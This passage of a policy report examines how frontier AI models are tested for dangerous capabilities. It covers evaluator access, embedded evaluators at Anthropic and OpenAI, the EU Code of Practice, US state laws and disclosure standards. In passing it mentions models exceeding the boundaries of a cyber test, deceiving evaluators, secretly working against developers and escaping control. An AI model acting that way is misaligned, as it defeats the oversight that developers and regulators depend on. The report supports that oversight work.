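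The usefulness of each part of access depends on the others. Evaluators can do little with permission to fine-tune if they have only one week, and four weeks of testing a model that refuses every dangerous request may reveal little about what it can do.

Longer windows would also need more staff. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so longer access brings more expert hours. But in November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If each had given outsiders access for the 20 business days before release, the three windows would have overlapped for almost three weeks. A specialist evaluator serving all three would have had to divide its team between them, so doubling the length of the windows would not have doubled the depth of testing.

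Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model could leak the methods that make it dangerous, or copy design details that a competitor would want. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners had found incidents in which models exceeded the boundaries of a cyber test. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most such risks with supervised access, time-limited accounts and on-site work.

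### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. The table lists the arrangements the companies had announced by the end of November.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices |
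| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
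| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training |

Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may challenge a redaction in public. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs approval before it publishes. Anthropic will pay Faculty for its work and already has a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's owner. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should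 have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The evaluators may see unreleased models, source code and training data as their task requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have a team of six for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

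Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. She notes that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

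Six people can examine only part of a large AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but leave the rest unreviewed. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report gives some idea of the workload. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages removed by Anthropic from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions, for just one section.

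The new access also covers few subjects. All four of OpenAI's evaluators study whether models behave as intended or whether the company would notice if they did not. No announced arrangement at either company is mainly about cyber, and only SecureBio's review is devoted to biology. Loss of control accounted for only 0.4% of the questions in the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied, but it now gets the closest outside scrutiny of any domain at the two companies. No embedded evaluator at either company has taken on persuasion.

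## Do rules and reporting standards prevent false assurance?

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to assess persuasion, even if its own safety framework leaves it out. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers of the most advanced general-purpose models whether or not they sign. The European Commission lets these developers rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with recalls if necessary. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

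### What the EU Code requires

The chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets a minimum for coverage. Signatories must assess all four risks the Code names, from CBRN weapons to harmful manipulation, even if they think one is unlikely. They must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and run some open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

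The minimum requirement is much less definite within each domain. Developers write their own scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and the Code asks only for an "appropriate" number of them in appropriate detail. A developer with a single cyber scenario might be in breach, but a regulator would have to argue that one was too few.

Appendix 3 sets minimum requirements for the depth of testing. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must at least match what the misuse actors in their scenarios could manage, and the tools they give the model must match its expected use. Testing teams need relevant expertise (a PhD or three years' work in the field, for example), enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can fix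 bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin to allow for under-elicitation.

The developer's scenarios therefore help to set the depth of testing. A developer whose cyber scenario involves a lone criminal needs to do less elicitation than one whose scenario involves a state's hacking unit. The state-of-the-art duty limits this effect, but only if the regulator knows what the state of the art is. Matching attackers is also a lower standard than outdoing them, which is Barnett and Thiergart's standard. The safety margin could make up the difference, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate". Loss of control may involve no misuse actor, so the depth of testing for it depends on the model's expected use and the state of the art.

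### When a developer cannot meet both

The Code has no rule for trading coverage against depth. Before release, a signatory must fully assess every risk it has identified and determine that the model's risks are acceptable. A single team that spent the 20 business days that the Code suggests on each of the four named risks in turn would need 16 weeks, so the Code in effect calls for several teams working at once. On a strict reading, a developer that is short of testers should delay the model rather than cut back the tests. That seems fair to ask of a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

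The Code eases the burden on developers in some places. They can run "lighter-touch" tests during development that need not meet Appendix 3. If the results warrant it, they must then increase the "breadth and/or depth" of the assessment, but they can choose which. Small companies can ask the AI Office for support and may write shorter reports.

Two exemptions could leave some domains with less scrutiny than readers would assume. The first applies to the rule that developers must bring in outside evaluators for each systemic risk. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, the developer can go ahead without them as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Searches are most likely to fail in domains with few specialists, such as manipulation or radiological weapons, which outsiders have also studied least.

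The second exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A new model can qualify if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, knows of no change that would materially raise the risk, and finds that the model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. It then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. This is sensible for minor updates. But any model on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. That reference may never have gone through a test that met Appendix 3, so the exemption can leave both models without a deep test.

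Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), staff of the Commission's research centre, similarly recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for models that reach a set capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk domains. This would save a great deal of effort, but it could miss a model with modest general ability and one narrow, dangerous strength.

The Code's effect also depends on who checks compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and worried that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the duties, and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the AI Act's training-compute threshold. An office that has to check many developers will find it easier to count the risks each one assessed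 than to judge whether the elicitation was good enough.

Early evidence on depth is mixed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) assessed companies against the Code's Appendix 3 and found that some had published nothing about elicitation. But the Code's reports go to the AI Office, so a developer may have told the regulator more than the public.

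### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

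That definition works as a loose list of domains. It leaves out persuasion, and its wording on cyberattacks does not seem to cover a hacker who stays in charge and uses a model as an assistant. The act sets no testing time, token budget or elicitation standard. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, largely follows the Californian approach, so neither state specifies how deep a test must go.

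California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is the closest these laws come to banning false assurance. It would probably apply to a developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model for dangerous biological capabilities, but it would be much harder to use against one that ran a light test and truthfully reported finding nothing.

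### Advice for evaluators short of money

Outside evaluators cannot delay a model while they hire more staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guide to automated tests for these evaluators. It recommends that they define what they are measuring before they start, acknowledge what the test excludes, and measure separate skills separately. They should also record each change to prompts or settings, with its reason and effect, and any settings they tried and dropped. The final report should state whether the model's safeguards were on.

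The guide also recommends tuning the elicitation on one set of tasks and reporting scores from another, with roughly 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Otherwise evaluators may fit their prompts to particular tasks and overestimate the model. But the split makes the final test smaller. A suite of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's cyber suite, would leave about 14 to 21. A model that failed all 71 tasks could still solve up to 4% of similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level. A model that failed a final set of 14 could solve up to 19%.

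When testing for a dangerous capability, evaluators should also count successes from the tuning set. An attacker can tune prompts too, so a working exploit counts even if the model produced it only after fifty rewrites. Separating the tuning and test sets keeps the average score accurate, and a report can maintain that separation while also listing every task the model solved at any stage.

The guide tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost when they choose how many tasks and repeats to run. It leaves open whether versions that use less computing power are good practice, and which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize. AISI's token experiments suggest that the answer to the first question differs by domain.

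The guide does not cover agent tasks in depth, expert assessment, uplift studies or how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step and still have no guidance on what it means when a test finds no dangerous capability.

In a separate post on priorities, France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, says evaluators should first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step, according to AISI's summary. They should then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile, and state the limits of their work in the report. The first step is a good way to cut tests that could not change any decision. But it can be circular, because if nobody plans to act on persuasion results, persuasion tests will look irrelevant, and without results nobody has a reason to start planning.

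### Proportionality

The network's guide refers evaluators with limited resources to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science* on how much testing a regulator may lawfully demand. Several contributors work at the EU AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the article turns the three legal steps for assessing proportionality into tests that an evaluation has to pass.

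An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's ability. A test that every model passes is not sensitive enough. An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative with less burden on the developer, counting both cost and intrusion into the business. Balancing means choosing among the evaluations that meet both conditions, according to how risky the model seems and what resources the developer has. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether the developer's constraints are self-imposed. A company that set itself a two-week deadline would presumably have a weak case for claiming it lacked time.

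They illustrate the method with one cyber scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test method | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is a weak signal | Low |
| BountyBench | Realistic working conditions and a wider range of tasks across the attack | Higher, with several systems to set up |
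| CyberGym | Many more and more varied flaws, so greater realism and statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

All three pass the necessity step, because each can provide something that the others cannot for less. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others if there were signs of higher risk. The evaluator would stop once it had enough confidence in the risk estimate, a goal to which Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight because EU law also requires precaution. A low screening score is most useful when the screen is easier than the real task, as HonestCyberEval is.

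The result of the necessity step can depend on how the regulator combines scores. Suppose one test covers many kinds of attack lightly, scoring 8 for breadth and 3 for depth, and costs $10,000. Another covers one kind thoroughly, scoring 3 for breadth and 8 for depth, and costs $8,000. If the regulator averages the scores, both tests get 5.5, and the broader one counts as unnecessary because it costs more. If the regulator keeps the scores separate, neither test is better on both measures, so both remain options. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single number can capture how informative a test is, and that someone must make a judgement where the evidence is insufficient. In this example, that judgement is the choice between depth and coverage.

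Their method also compares tests for a given risk and has no procedure for deciding whether the next $10,000 should go to cyber or biology. Their closest suggestion is that proportionality favours a few key scenarios that represent many others. That could save a lot of work in cyber, but their three methods exclude whole classes of attack, such as breaking encryption. Across domains, the weak agreement between rankings on agent safety benchmarks suggests that a representative scenario may be hard to find.

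The method also leaves out the harm done when readers mistake a light test for a thorough one. It weighs information against burden, so a light test passes easily if it is mildly informative and adds little burden.

### What should accompany a clean result

Reporting rules could supply the missing part. A reader who sees "no dangerous capability found" needs at least the following to interpret it.

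| Disclosure | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Domains and routes to harm that nobody tested | Taking silence for a clean result |
| Whether each domain had a screen or a deep test | Taking a few days' work for a few weeks' |
| Limits on tokens, time and attempts | Taking a run that hit its cap for inability |
| Elicitation methods, and any safeguards left on | Taking a refusal for inability |
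| Gain in score over the last doubling of the budget | Taking a score that was still rising for the model's limit |

None of this needs much space. A report on a hypothetical model might say that evaluators ran 71 cyber tasks five times each on a version trained not to refuse, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that the score rose by 3 points over the last doubling of the token limit. It might add that the only biology test was a question set, which the model answered without tools, and that nobody tested persuasion. A government would learn more from those few lines than from a page of scores.

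Existing standards cover parts of the list. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of the international network agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, with its elicitation, and that headline findings should be easy for non-specialists to understand. These aims conflict whenever a plain headline merges a deep test with a shallow one.

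Canada's AI Safety Institute proposed in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) that evaluators disclose, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. To illustrate the uncertainty, a score of 83 on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of 74% to 89% on similar questions. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds the evaluator's identity, the resources and access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. It found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, including the level of access to the model, and that most regulations gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

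The most detailed reporting standard, STREAM, covers chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test represents, how they built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how the results affected their conclusions. A three-page template makes the standard fairly easy to comply with.

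These standards mostly describe one test at a time. A developer could fully comply with STREAM when reporting its virology test and never mention that it had not tested chemistry. Canada's list does not explicitly include the domains an evaluator skipped. The network's guide requires evaluators to state what a test excludes, but only for the skill the test measures, not for the whole testing programme. Most of the false assurance in the earlier six-domain example came from untested domains that readers assumed were safe, so the first row of the table probably matters most, and existing standards handle it worst.

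Disclosure also cannot give readers the number they need most, the probability that the test would have found the capability if it was there. Evaluators could estimate it roughly by reporting how a model already known to have the capability scored on the same test. If that model also failed, the new model's failure would be very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

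Publishing some details would help attackers. Canada's institute would withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, methods for getting past safeguards, and enough of each test set to keep it out of models' training data. The public would instead get a description of how evaluators built and validated the material. Governments and trusted oversight bodies could see more, and developers would need the full findings to fix the problems. The Frontier Model Forum has likewise proposed reporting tiers for biological tests, based on how sensitive the information is.

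This objection applies to only part of the table. Nobody can use a token limit or the slope of a score curve to build a weapon. The list of untested routes is more sensitive because it could guide an attacker. Evaluators could publish the untested domains and give the untested routes within them only to governments. Disclosing that they did not test radiological weapons, for example, would give an attacker little help, since anyone with access to the model can find out what it will do by asking it.

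Reporting rules may also reward the wrong kind of testing. Because coverage is easier to check than depth, a developer that must report on each of four risks may run four light tests where two thorough ones would have found more. Canada's institute warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming. Requiring depth figures for each domain would help, but a developer can inflate those too, for example by allowing 50 million tokens on medical questions where extra tokens make no difference. The performance gain from the last doubling of the token budget is harder to manipulate, but a flat curve caused by a poor scaffold would still look like a plateau.

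Under voluntary standards, evaluators can also lose work by being candid. An evaluator that lists five untested domains looks less thorough than a rival that tested the same domains and lists no gaps, and the developer paying for the work may prefer the rival. Emmerson and colleagues found that only half of their participants understood what a safety score left out, which suggests that many readers would not notice that the rival's report has the same gaps. A rule requiring every evaluator to list its untested domains would remove this disadvantage, because an evaluator could then leave a domain off the list only by testing it or by lying.
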